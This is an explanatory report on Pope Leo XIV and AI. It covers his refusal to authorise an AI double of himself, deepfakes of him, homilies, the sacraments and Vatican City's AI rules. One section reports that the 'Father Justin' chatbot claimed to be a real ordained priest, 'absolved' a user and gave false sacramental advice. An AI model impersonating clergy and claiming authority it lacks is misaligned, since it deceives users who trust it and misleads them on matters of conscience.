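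Trump wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and that it had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. He was therefore not claiming that companies should be free to do anything, but a safeguard that consists of one capable president lasts only as long as that president is in office. His point about China is stronger, since a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Altman responded by asking for the government's help with international coordination.

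Two weeks later, on 28 September, a reporter on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks from AI and what the United States and China should do. Leo said he was not in "panic mode" and "I sleep at night", but he thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He did not think the concerns were "fake news, as some have said", intended to gain a financial or other benefit. According to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Says He's Not Losing* (2026), which has his fullest answer, he wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to sit down together, and said the Vatican was working to ensure that AI never became able to destroy humanity.

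*Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (Associated Press, 2026) presented Pope Leo's remarks as a reply to the president. In substance they were, but Leo didn't name Trump, and his remark about financial benefit fits Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at least as well. *Pope rejects AI "fake news" claims after Trump calls fears a "hoax"* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Huang had suggested the panic was a way for the cybersecurity industry to find new business. Leo did criticise Huang on the plane, for promoting guardrails while opposing any limits or government regulation. His criticism of an opponent of regulation won't reassure anyone who thinks the Vatican is too close to Anthropic.

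After Leo spoke, a White House official told Lotz that the hoax Trump meant was Democrats' use of AI fears to gain political advantage before the midterm elections. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a post about AI destroying humanity. But the administration was talking to the people it criticised, and Trump had dined with Amodei the night before Leo's remarks.

The exchange also partly addresses the criticism that *Magnifica Humanitas* ignored catastrophic risks. Leo has now said that these risks deserve attention, though only in an interview.

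### Diplomats and scientists

Leo's other contacts in these months were more conventional. In July he sent a message to the AI for Good summit, a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State and chief diplomat, signed the message, which assured delegates of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue" at an "epochal turning point", according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI*.

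On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, Parolin was much blunter at the Italian Parliament. He said the future of humanity was "really at stake", worried that some countries wanted to "go it alone", and called for common rules that everyone would help make. From 20 to 22 September, researchers, policymakers and people who work on resolving conflicts met in Rome for AI4Peace, a new conference on how AI might help prevent wars and protect human rights. Ciucci read out a message from Leo asking for technology that would "serve the dignity of every person".

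The most substantial meeting took place at the Vatican on 30 October. The Pontifical Academy for Life organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Leo offered the scientists five considerations, which Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* sets out:

- The future of AI is still open.
- Machines are tools and not persons. Leo opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".
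- People must never delegate certain decisions to machines. Leo's examples were a target list in war and a border control database, where a human being can become "a mere data point".
- AI must serve the common good.
- The world already knows many of the right ethical principles, and now needs institutions that can put them into practice.

The argument about legal personhood is more practical than Leo's earlier case against conscious machines. If the loan program were the defendant, the bank could avoid liability and leave the rejected borrower to sue the software. That is a good reason to keep people and companies liable, whether or not machines turn out to be conscious.

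Leo called the fifth consideration the "most urgent", according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy for harm. The Rome Call offers none of these. In 2020 the Vatican wanted companies to agree on principles, but by 2026 Leo was saying that principles were no longer lacking.

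The guests were also very different from those at the launch. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the leading developers admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed in building superhuman machines. He wanted them to turn back. The Vatican would probably not have given him a platform if it had become a mouthpiece for AI companies.

### How much influence the Vatican has had

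Influence is easiest to trace in company documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have. Anthropic listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior official in the Vatican's culture and education department, among the outsiders who had commented. The list shows that Anthropic asked for Catholic advice, but not which passages changed.

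AI companies may also have influenced the Vatican. In the encyclical, Leo describes AI systems as "grown" more than built, and The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that Anthropic uses the same language. The description is reasonable, but the shared language weakens an argument Wagman (2026) made soon after the launch, that when Silicon Valley and the Holy See agree, governments should ask what the two know that governments don't. The two had spent months in conversation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

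Events that followed Leo's requests were not necessarily responses to them. Leo called for a slower pace in May, and Amodei did the same in September, but Amodei gave his own reasons, including an attack that took place after the encyclical came out. Anthropic had already refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons before the encyclical.

The Catholic Herald lists Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, and JD Vance, the American vice president, among the public figures who engaged with the letter, though such attention is still far from legislation. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* quotes Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, expressing hope in October that the Vatican "can help steer AI development onto a better pro-human path".

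The technology industry has had more visible success than the Vatican in influencing policy. On 21 May, four days before the launch, Trump postponed an executive order on regulating AI hours before he was due to sign it. He had heard objections from technology executives and Sacks. The Vatican cannot point to a law or vote that changed because Leo asked.

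## Why did Pope Leo refuse an AI version of himself?

In 2025 someone asked Pope Leo to authorise an AI double of himself, and he refused. He can't write the law for AI companies, but he can decide what anyone does with his authorisation. He discussed the request in only a few sentences of an interview, so readers have to piece together his full argument, partly from what he wrote and said later.

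### The request

Pope Leo said someone had asked for "authorization to create an artificial me" for a website, according to USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025), a Catholic News Service report on the US bishops' website. Anybody would be able to sign on for "a personal audience with 'the pope'", and the artificial pope would answer their questions. Leo replied, "I'm not going to authorize that." He added that the pope was "high on the list" of people whom no avatar should represent.

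Some reports make him sound more absolute than the English text that reporters received. In CNA's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025), which a Catholic news agency translated from Spanish, he says that if anyone shouldn't have an avatar, it's the pope. In the English text, other people may also be among those who shouldn't have one.

The interviewer was Elise Ann Allen, Leo's biographer and the senior correspondent of the Catholic news site Crux. CNA dates the interview to 10 July 2025 and Catholic News Service to 30 July. According to Crux (2025), Allen interviewed Leo on both dates, for about an hour and a half each time. On 10 July, at the papal summer residence in Castel Gandolfo, they discussed his life, missionary work and career. On 30 July, at his residence in the Vatican, they discussed current issues in the Church and the world, including AI. CNA's own article supports the later date, because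 in it Leo mentions his three months as pope. He had been pope for almost twelve weeks on 30 July, but for only nine on 10 July.

Penguin published the book in Peru on 18 September 2025, and the full transcript came out the same day. USCCB's *In interview, pope talks about abuse crisis, Trump, following Pope Francis* records that excerpts had appeared on 14 September. The AI pope was a small part of a long conversation, and Associated Press' *Pope Leo talks Trump, sex abuse scandals, LGBTQ+ welcome and China* (2025) left it out of its highlights on half a dozen subjects.

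Leo said only that "someone" had made the request. Catholic News Service, CNA and the German technology site heise online, in *Leo XIV does not want to become an AI pope*, don't name the person either. So it isn't publicly clear whether the request came from a large company, a Catholic developer or a lone enthusiast. It also isn't clear whether the double would have had Leo's voice, or whether anyone at the Vatican would have checked its answers. Leo's short description is the only basis for judging the plan.

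### What he said then and what he added later

Later in the interview, Leo raised two concerns about AI in general. He granted that AI had done great things in medicine, but he saw a danger of "creating a fake world" in which people no longer know what is true. He also said that human life makes sense because of "human beings and encounter", and that people discover the presence of God in their relationships with one another. He thought it would be very difficult to discover that presence in AI.

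Leo had already been the subject of AI fakes. In June, AI-made pictures of him falling down a flight of stairs had circulated online, and a worried acquaintance asked him whether he was all right. Leo told Allen that the fakes were apparently so good that people thought it was him.

Catholic News Service described human dignity and jobs as the core of Pope Leo's concern about AI. Those worries explain a lot about the encyclical, but they give little reason to refuse this website, which would have put few people, if any, out of work.

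Texts that Leo wrote for other occasions suggest further reasons for his refusal. On 29 September 2025, eleven days after the interview appeared, the Vatican's media department announced that Leo had chosen "Preserving human voices and faces" as the theme of the Church's next annual day on the media (Dicastery for Communication, *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026*, 2025). The timing suggests that the subject was on his mind, though he may have chosen the theme without thinking of the website.

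Leo XIV's message for the day, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* (2026), followed on 24 January. In it he calls faces and voices "sacred" because God gave them to people and they reveal who each person is. He points out that the ancient Greeks used their word for "face" to mean a person, and he connects the Latin word for "person" with sound. Word histories can't prove anything about AI, but the thought behind them is sensible. A man who hears his mother's voice on the phone knows that she is there, as well as what she is telling him. A good copy of her voice would make him feel that she was there when she wasn't.

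In the same message, Leo warns against naive reliance on AI as an "oracle" for every kind of advice. He thinks chatbots that are always available and excessively "affectionate" can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". An AI pope would combine the two dangers, because it would offer advice on everything in the voice of a man many Catholics love and trust.

Leo also complains that AI can usurp people's faces and voices, and he asks for education to protect people against others using their image without consent. That part of the message applies to deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people saying or doing things they didn't. It doesn't apply to the website, because the person behind it asked for consent.

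The Vatican then held a conference on the theme in Rome on 21 May 2026. Leo received the participants the next day (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”*, 2026), three days before he presented his encyclical.

In paragraph 100 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that when words "are simulated, they do not build genuine relationships ...". He adds that imitated care is especially risky for people who lack real bonds. Such people might well have been among the website's most regular visitors.

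Leo was blunter with a group of young people at a Rome parish on 29 November 2026. Collins (2026) reports in *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome* that Leo said chatbots are "not conscious" and "not friends", and that people who talk to them only think they are having a dialogue. Leo had seen a statistic about the high percentage of young people who call a chatbot their best friend. He didn't give a source, but Collins connects the remark with a 2025 Common Sense Media survey, in which 31 per cent of American teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. This finding is weaker than the one Leo described, since a teenager can enjoy talking to a program without thinking of it as a best friend.

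### The argument in steps

Together, the interview and the later texts support an argument like this one. The brackets show which steps are Leo's own.

1. People find meaning in encounters with other people, and can discover God there. (Leo, in the interview.)
2. A program can simulate such an encounter but can't take part in one. (Leo, in the encyclical and in November 2026.)
3. The website would have offered a simulated encounter as a personal audience with the pope. (Leo's description of the request.)
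4. Simulations of this kind make it harder for people to know what is true. (Leo, in the interview, about AI in general.)
5. Catholics owe respect to what a pope teaches, so many would give the double's answers more weight than an ordinary chatbot's. (Not Leo's. The first half is Church teaching and the second is a prediction.)
6. Neither the pope nor anyone acting for him would have decided what the double told a particular person. (Not Leo's. It assumes that the program composed its own answers.)
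7. A pope should not lend his name to guidance that neither he nor anyone acting for him has given. (Not Leo's.)
8. So the pope should not authorise the double. (Leo's conclusion.)

Leo's own premises would count against an AI double of almost anybody, such as a dead grandmother or a favourite teacher, so they don't explain why the pope should be high on the list of people who shouldn't have one. The added premises about authority explain that, and they are probably close to what he meant, although he didn't state them to Allen.

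The second step of the argument doesn't depend on the unsettled question of whether a machine could ever have a mind. Even if the program were conscious, a visitor to the website would be meeting the program and not Leo.

The premises about authority don't require any view about God or consciousness. A secular court would not let an AI double of a judge hand down rulings she had never seen, however well it imitated her earlier ones.

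### A question about a second marriage

Suppose Marta, a divorced Catholic, asks the double whether she may marry again. The Church teaches that a valid, consummated marriage between two baptised people lasts until one of them dies, even if a court grants a divorce. If Marta's first husband is alive, the usual answer is no. But a Church court might find that the marriage was never valid, for example because he had secretly decided never to have children, and then she would be free to marry. If they married only at the town hall, without the Church's permission, the Church would normally not consider the marriage valid because Marta is Catholic, and her diocese might be able to settle the matter from documents.

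The right answer depends on facts that Marta may not think to mention. Suppose the double doesn't ask where she married and tells her in Leo's voice that she can't remarry while her first husband is alive, so she breaks off her engagement. If her first wedding was at the town hall, she has probably given up her fiancé because of a mistake.

A good program might ask the right questions, and it might well draw on more Church law than many priests know. But a company's software would have composed even a correct answer, using papal texts and the company's own instructions. The answer would not come from Leo, who doesn't know that Marta exists, or from a bishop or a Church court. Marta could still reasonably tell her family that the pope had said so, particularly if the Vatican had approved the website. The real Leo would most likely have told her to take her case to her diocese, so the double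 would seem to offer her more than a real audience would.

If a parish priest gives Marta bad advice, she can go back to him or complain to his bishop. If the double gives her bad advice, the company will point to its terms of use, and the Vatican will say that the words were not Leo's. That would be true, but embarrassing if he had authorised the service. Marta would be left with the "faceless entity" that Leo warned about when he opposed legal personhood for AI.

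The mistake would also be hard to correct. When a pope says something wrong or unclear in public, reporters notice and the Vatican can publish a clarification. A Church court gives a written decision, which Marta could appeal to a higher court. The double would have answered one woman in private, and perhaps given the next a different answer. The company would need records of intimate conversations to find everyone the double had misled. If the double answered a million questions and got one in a thousand wrong, the company would have to find a thousand people.

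Defenders of an AI pope could reply that parish priests, taken together, probably make mistakes more often than that. They may be right. But people know that a priest can be wrong and that they can ask another one, and it is harder to get a second opinion on an answer that seems to come from the pope.

### Speechwriters and recorded messages

Popes have long delivered words that others drafted, and they now have staff to run their social media accounts. They also record messages for people they will never meet. In June 2026, Leo sent a video to the Steubenville Summer Youth Conferences, a series of Catholic gatherings in the United States, and told participants that true joy isn't found on electronic devices or social media, according to AgenSIR's *Leone XIV* (2026). If Leo can speak through a recording and through sentences an aide wrote, objecting to an AI version of himself may seem fussy.

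The best reply is that a pope would be approving an AI double before it had composed its words, which it would do in conversations he would never see. By contrast, he sees a speech before he gives it and can cross out anything he disagrees with. Once he has delivered it, it is his, and everyone can hold him to the same words.

Social media posts are a harder case because Leo probably doesn't read every one before it appears. But someone on his staff does, and because the posts are public, he can have them corrected. The same is true of messages that officials send on his behalf. When Cardinal Parolin signed Leo's message to the AI for Good summit, delegates knew who had vouched for it. A pope can delegate a task to someone who understands it and answers to him for the result, but in the Vatican's view a program can do neither.

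This reply would not rule out every papal website. If a program only matched Marta's question to passages Leo had written, and showed her the source and date of each, the answers would be in his own words. But few people would call using it an audience with the pope, because it would be a search engine.

### People who will never meet a pope

If Leo met fifty Catholics a day for ten minutes each, he would need about 77,000 years to meet all 1.4 billion. A housebound woman in the Philippines will almost certainly never talk to him, and she might find an AI version of him comforting.

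Leo does want the Church to use AI to reach people. Catholic News Service reports in USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* that his message to a conference of Catholic developers was the first in which he directly linked AI's promise to the Church's missionary work. Matthew Sanders, a developer who helped organise the event, spoke of "billions of people who do not yet know Christ".

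But a pope can reach many people without an AI double. Leo's post on X about the encyclical drew more than 21 million views, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Surprising Reach of Pope Leo’s New Doctrine on AI* (2026). The website would have made visitors feel that he was paying attention to them personally when he was not. A neighbour or parish priest who visited the housebound woman would be much less famous but would actually be thinking about her.

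That reply is less satisfying in places where Catholics see a priest only a few times a year. A program that explained Church teaching could do some good there. It would not need Leo's face, though, and without his face people would be less likely to mistake its answers for his.

### Would a label be enough?

The website could have told visitors on every page that they were talking to software. In his January message, Leo asks media companies to label AI-generated content clearly. If visitors knew what they were using, it would be hard to say the website had deceived them.

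The evidence on AI labels isn't encouraging. eNCA's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood YouTube, TikTok* reported that an investigation by the news agency AFP in June 2025 had found a TikTok video of a fake Pope Leo with some 32.9 million views. The video fooled people even though it carried an AI label. On YouTube, the labels appeared near the bottom of a description that viewers had to click to open. But signing up for an AI pope is different from scrolling past a video. A prominent label would probably prevent most of the deception on a sign-up website, so Leo's worry about a fake world is not, by itself, a strong reason to refuse a well-labelled double.

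Labelling the program as AI would not remove his worry about false relationships. Teenagers who find an AI companion as satisfying as their friends generally know that it is software but become attached to it anyway. A label would not remove the worry about authority either. One saying "This is not the pope and these answers are not Church teaching" would be honest, but it would be odd to give such a program his name and his blessing. One saying "Authorised by the Holy See" would make people trust answers that nobody there had read.

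A visitor could also record the double's answer about second marriages, crop out the warning label and post the clip. Viewers would have good reason to believe that it came from an official papal website.

### Fake popes

Many people have attributed statements to Leo that he never made. He had been pope for less than three weeks when the German broadcaster DW published *Fact check* (2025), on misinformation about him, some of it AI-generated.

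The best-known early fake was a 36-minute YouTube video in which Leo appeared to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Its makers altered real footage of an audience on 12 May to match an AI-generated English speech, according to the American site Zeale. America Magazine (2025) noted that the accent was not Leo's.

By June there were hundreds of fabricated sermons and speeches in English and Spanish, according to *TikTok, YouTube rack up views of AI-generated Pope sermons* (2025), an AFP report in The Express Tribune. In September the Vatican's media department told CNA that it had reported hundreds of accounts, mostly on YouTube. Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of ‘deepfake’ images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025) says most of the videos had only a few hundred views, but some had enormous audiences.

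| Video of Leo | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech praising Traoré (YouTube) | At least 1 million before YouTube closed the account | Catholic World Report |
| Fake sermon in Spanish about supportive women (TikTok) | 9.6 million | eNCA |
| Fake with an AI label (TikTok) | 32.9 million | eNCA |
| Fake remarks on the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk (YouTube) | Over 445,000 in a week | Catholic World Report |
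| Most popular real video on the pope's Instagram page, June 2025 | No more than 6 million | eNCA |

At least two of the fake videos drew more views than anything on Pope Leo's official page, though the comparison with Instagram is a little unfair because videos spread differently on TikTok.

Many of the fakes seemed harmless, such as reflections on the Eucharist that Leo might have given. In Santa Clara University's *AI-generated Pope Sermons Flood YouTube, TikTok*, Brian Green, an ethicist at the university, says that even these "make whatever [Leo] actually says less believable". He adds that a channel could use bland sermons to win viewers' trust before making its fake pope say something outrageous.

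The fakes of autumn 2026 were more intrusive and more political. When Leo went into the Gemelli hospital in Rome in October, AI-made pictures appeared that seemed to show him in his room and gave the impression that someone had violated his privacy, according to *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale e quelle foto generate* (2026) in the Italian weekly Famiglia Cristiana. During street protests across Europe, a Russian disinformation campaign called Matrioska made fake news reports about him in the style of AFP and the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. The campaign presented Leo as a victim of the unrest and claimed that he blamed western European leaders for it, according to *La Russia diffonde notizie false sul Papa per screditare i leader europei* (2026) by IDMO, an Italian group that monitors digital media.

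### What the Vatican has done about them

The Vatican mostly reports fake accounts to the platforms and asks for their removal. Its media department said in August 2025 that it was receiving dozens of reports about such accounts every day and could not publicly refute every fake. Vatican News published a warning in several languages after the Traoré video, and the department has asked its newsletter readers to report suspicious posts. The department also wants more teaching on how to judge what appears online, which Leo asked for again in his January message.

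Platforms act on some complaints. YouTube closed 17 of the 26 channels on a list AFP gave it, and TikTok removed 11 accounts with more than 1.3 million followers combined. But it took a news agency's investigation to get those accounts taken down, and new ones appear as quickly as old ones are removed.

The Vatican's simplest advice, and probably its most useful, is to look for a supposed quotation on its own websites. It says, "If it is not there, it is most probably a fake." Anyone with an internet connection can check this without having to spot odd lip movements or a wrong accent.

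An authorised double would have ruined that test. It would have kept producing new statements in Leo's name in private conversations, and almost none of them would have appeared on the Vatican's websites. A Catholic who saw a clip of Leo saying something strange would have had no easy way to tell whether it was a fake or a real recording of the official double. Leo didn't make this argument, but it may be the most practical reason for the refusal.

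An official AI pope might draw some people who like bland sermons away from the fakes. But it would be much too dull for people who click on a video of the pope announcing his resignation, because they want to hear something shocking.

### What refusing permission can and cannot prevent

Because Leo refused, Catholics know that he didn't authorise any website offering an audience with an AI Pope Leo. When the Vatican complains to a platform about one imitation, it doesn't have to explain why another is acceptable. If he had agreed, he would also have been responsible for answers like the one Marta got.

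Leo's refusal does much less to stop people who never ask his permission. Hours of his speeches are online, enough for anyone with ordinary software to copy his voice, and his writings are free to read. A court might stop a company that has a known address and something to lose, but it would have far more trouble with an anonymous channel, and the people running a Russian disinformation campaign don't care whether he consents. He also can't stop someone from asking a general-purpose chatbot to reply in the style of the pope.

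Leo's refusal applied only to an AI version of himself. A remark in an interview doesn't forbid bishops from approving AI doubles of themselves, or developers from building chatbots that play priests or saints. The person who asked Leo remains unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether that person dropped the idea or built the website anyway.

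## What may AI do in Catholic preaching, counsel and worship?

The Catholic Church has no single rule on what AI may do in a parish. It has firm doctrine about the sacraments, some advice from Leo XIV about preaching, and regulations that apply only inside Vatican City. Catholic developers have had to work out the rest by trial and error. In general, Church authorities and ordinary Catholics have accepted software that finds or translates religious texts, and have objected when software speaks as if it had faith or holy orders.

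### Can a priest use AI to write a homily?

On 19 February 2026, Leo met the priests of Rome and answered their questions behind closed doors. One priest asked how the clergy could be effective in a city where religion is losing ground. Leo advised them to get to know their communities, then added, "I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence!" (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, 2026, English text). A homily is the talk a priest or deacon gives at Mass after the Bible readings.

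Leo gave two reasons. He thinks a priest's intelligence needs exercise, just as muscles die if people don't use them. More importantly, a true homily shares faith, and AI "will never be able to share the faith". He told the priests that people want to see their priest's faith and his experience of having known and loved Christ.

The first reason is sensible but not specific to AI, since a priest who copies his homily from a book doesn't exercise his mind either. The second reason would apply even if the program wrote beautifully. But preachers have long borrowed words. Augustine, the fifth-century bishop and theologian, allowed those who could speak well but not compose to memorise other people's sermons. If a priest can use Augustine's words to share his faith, he can presumably use a program's, as long as he believes them.

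Leo's best reply is that a homily should suit the parish. If the local factory closed on Tuesday, an AI program won't have that information. The priest can type it in, but he still has to do most of the work, which is deciding what the people who lost their jobs need to hear.

Leo's remark was advice, though some headlines made it sound like an order, including *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* (Mares, 2026). He said "I invite you", and L'Unione Sarda's *The Pope to Roman priests* describes him as speaking "jokingly but not entirely". As bishop of Rome he could have made a rule for his own clergy, but he didn't. He does seem to think the problem is real. *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* (Mancini, 2026) quotes a priest who was there as saying that Leo "now sees and hears" it happening.

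Leo also didn't define "prepare". His reasons are strong objections to having a program draft the talk, but they barely apply to using one to find a half-remembered quotation. He is comfortable with technology himself, and told the priests that he keeps the breviary, the Church's book of daily prayers, on his phone.

In June, Pope Leo joked to Spain's bishops over lunch that he had asked an AI system what the pope should say to them. He said its answer began, "Pope Francis would say", and he had to point out that there was another pope now. *Pope Leo jokes AI still thinks Francis is pope* (Guzik, 2026) cites an unnamed source close to the bishops' conference for the story. Leo went on to say that Christians follow a different "algorithm", which leads them to love and accompany people.

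### Why a machine cannot hear confession or celebrate Mass

The Church's position on the sacraments is much firmer. In Catholic teaching, only an ordained priest can absolve sins or consecrate the bread and wine at Mass, because Christ acts through him. The Church ordains only baptised men, which rules out a machine whether or not it is conscious. Even if God gave a machine a soul, as Cutter thinks possible, it could not absolve anyone, just as a nun or a lay professor of theology cannot.

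A priest must also intend to do what the Church does. An actor who speaks the words of consecration in a film consecrates nothing. This requirement matters most for baptism, because in an emergency anyone, even a non-Christian, may baptise by using water and the right words with the right intention. Since ordination isn't required, the reason a hospital robot couldn't baptise a dying baby has to be that the robot intends nothing. That depends on Leo's disputed claim that AI systems don't understand what they produce.

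The sacraments require people to be present. Vatican officials have said that absolution by telephone is probably invalid, even with a real priest on the line. A Catholic can pray along with a televised Mass but can't receive Communion that way.

Software can still help someone prepare for confession. In 2011 an American bishop approved a phone app that took Catholics through questions about their sins beforehand. The Vatican's spokesman said then that nobody could confess to an iPhone. A chatbot could do the same job, perhaps better, but the penitent would still have to confess to a priest.

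### AI as a substitute for God

In *Antiqua et Nova* (Holy See Press Office, 2025), the two dicasteries warn that people who have drifted away from God may turn to AI for meaning. They call it idolatry to put something human-made in God's place. They quote a psalm that mocks idols for having mouths but not speaking, and say AI may be more seductive than those idols because it can speak, or seems to. The dicasteries conclude that anyone who worshipped an AI would really be worshipping humanity, since people build these systems and train them on human writing.

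The warning makes more sense as one about deference than about literal belief, since hardly anybody thinks a chatbot is God. A woman who asks a program for the date of Easter is using a tool. She gives it a role that no tool should have if she lets it decide whether she should leave her husband, and stops praying about the decision or asking anyone else.

Leo's own account of chatbots in *Magnifica Humanitas* is milder. He grants that their words of advice and empathy can be helpful but warns of "the illusion of a relationship", as NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* (2026) notes.

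### Father Justin

The American group Catholic Answers, which explains and defends Church teaching, had already shown how easily a religious chatbot can create that illusion when it launched "Father Justin" on 23 April 2024. *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (Christian, 2024) reports that an AI consultant who listened to the group's radio show had proposed the project. Staff worked on it for four or five months and tested it with questions from real callers. The character began as a Franciscan friar called Brother Geppetto, but the developers changed him to a grey-bearded priest and left the Basilica of St Francis in Assisi in the background.

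Catholic Answers wanted a figure who conveyed knowledge and authority, and its IT director was confident that users would "not mistake the AI for a human being", as America (2024) reported. But the design encouraged that mistake. Father Justin, the AI character, addressed users as "my child", and they had to speak their questions rather than type them, which The Lamp's *Electric Priest* calls a "distinctly humanizing design decision".

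Father Justin's answers were worse. The chatbot claimed to be a real priest who lived in Assisi and had felt called to the priesthood from a young age, according to Al-Sibai in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers*. Another user reported that it claimed a living bishop had ordained it and that it could perform marriages. Deseret News (2024) reported that when a woman began with the words Catholics use to open a confession, the chatbot ended the exchange by "absolving" her. It also told someone that it was fine to baptise a baby in Gatorade.

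Catholics on social media objected both to the answers and to the idea of a cartoon priest. By about five in the afternoon on 24 April, the Father Justin character had stopped responding. It returned a few hours later as "Justin", wearing a button-down shirt. In *Just “Justin” for Now*, the group's president, Check (2024), promised a new lay character and joked that nobody had laicised Justin (removed him from the clergy) "because he never was a real priest!" Check admitted that his team hadn't expected anyone to seek absolution from "a computer graphic".

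Check complained to Christian that some users had tried to trick the program. He said staff had checked the log and found that one person who got it to make a mistake had a substantial background in AI. This is a fair point about how typical the errors were, but a program that claims to be a priest when an expert pushes it may also do so when a confused or desperate person does. His remark also shows that staff could look up what users had said, and users had to give an email address and a phone number. By contrast, a priest who revealed what someone told him in confession would be excommunicated automatically.

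Church Times reported that a Mr Sorensen, who spoke for the project, said he would change the avatar's look and backstory "to avoid scandalising people unnecessarily", but feared that Catholics would fall behind if they didn't work on AI at all. Father Thomas Dailey, who teaches preaching at a seminary in Pennsylvania, praised Catholic Answers for listening to the criticism.

The change of clothes solved one problem. When Al-Sibai went back, Justin said it was an AI and had never been a priest. But in the same answer it still gave an invented biography, saying it had dedicated its life to studying the faith. Changing its clothes also could not correct its wrong answer about baptism with Gatorade, since the Church requires water. Some Catholics have gone further than simulating a priest, and later in 2024 a chapel in Lucerne installed an AI Jesus.

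### Tools that search Church documents

Magisterium AI has caused much less trouble. It was created by Matthew Harvey Sanders, the developer who hopes AI will reach billions of people who don't yet know Christ. He was a guest at the Vatican launch of the encyclical, and the Archdiocese of Toronto has published a series by him, which is excerpted in *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (Sanders, 2026). Nobody in Rome seems to find his program embarrassing, though none of this amounts to official approval of it.

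Tools of this kind first search a library of Church documents for passages relevant to the user's question. A language model then uses those passages to write an answer that cites them. The user can open a cited document and check whether a pope or council really said it. Users of Father Justin had only the chatbot's own words to rely on. A search tool with an up-to-date library is also less likely to misidentify the current pope.

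The difference is small in several respects. The model still writes the answer, and it can misstate a passage that the search correctly found. A footnote may make people trust the answer more even if they never open it. Church documents differ greatly in authority, so a program that cites a minor papal speech and a council in the same way can mislead without misquoting either. The name "Magisterium" also suggests an authority that no software has.

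Personal questions are the hardest. If Marta, the divorced woman who wants to remarry, asked such a tool for advice, it could quote the Church's teaching accurately and still mislead her by not asking where her first wedding took place. She would at least know that she had read a general rule, not a ruling on her case, and a well-designed tool would tell her so and refer her to her diocese.

One way to tell the two kinds of program apart is to imagine deleting everything the software wrote. The user of a good search tool would still have a useful list of passages, but nothing would remain of Father Justin's answers.

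Archive work raises few of these problems. In a project called In Codice Ratio, researchers at Roma Tre University trained software to transcribe medieval handwriting from the Vatican's archive. If the software misreads a word, a historian can check the original page. Machine translation is closer to preaching, because the congregation hears words the priest didn't choose. But the priest still decides what to tell them, and anyone who knows both languages can correct the translation.

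### Vatican City's own rules

The Vatican does have written regulations on AI for its own territory. Vatican City State announced that its guidelines, issued as Decree DCCII, would take effect on 1 January 2025. They run to 13 pages. According to the National Catholic Register, the state's institutions may not use AI in ways that:

- create social inequalities or violate human dignity;
- cause people physical or psychological harm;
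- conflict with the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Vatican's institutional activities.

The last of these would probably have kept an AI pope off Vatican City's computers even if Leo had not refused permission. It is also very broad, so much depends on who interprets it. Vatican City State reported that the head of its government, Sister Raffaella Petrini, has appointed a five-member commission to oversee experiments with AI, including officials from the legal, computing and security offices.

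Under the more exact rule for the courts, only a human magistrate may interpret the law, weigh the evidence or decide a sentence, according to The Good Newsroom's *Vatican City State Puts AI Guidelines in Place* (2025). Confession is similar, because Church law describes the confessor as a judge as well as a healer. In both cases the Vatican wants a person to hear the account and take responsibility for the decision.

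These rules don't apply to the entire Roman Curia, the departments that help the pope govern the Church, according to Catholic News Agency's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* (2025). They also don't bind parish priests in other countries. The city's government planned to pass more detailed laws during 2025, and by April 2026 it had formal guidelines and monitoring structures in operation, according to Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026).

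### Did AI write parts of the encyclical?

Soon after *Magnifica Humanitas* came out, the AI researcher Linch Zhang argued in *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* that a language model, probably Anthropic's Claude, had written significant parts of the letter. He thought that Leo probably hadn't used it but that some Vatican officials had, which would be roughly what Leo had asked his priests not to do.

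Zhang first examined style. He counted 127 em dashes, the long dashes that chatbots often use. *Dilexit Nos*, an encyclical Francis published in 2024, has none, though it has 26 shorter dashes. The word "genuinely", which Claude uses often, appears nine times, and never in *Dilexit Nos*. He also found many groups of three parallel phrases, but Benedict XVI used a lot of those too.

He then put the first twenty paragraphs through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 11 per cent of that text, mainly in paragraphs 7 and 8, where Leo introduces Babel and Jerusalem. Belshaw says some paragraphs scored between 40 and 100 per cent in Zhang's analysis. None of these figures is an estimate for the whole letter.

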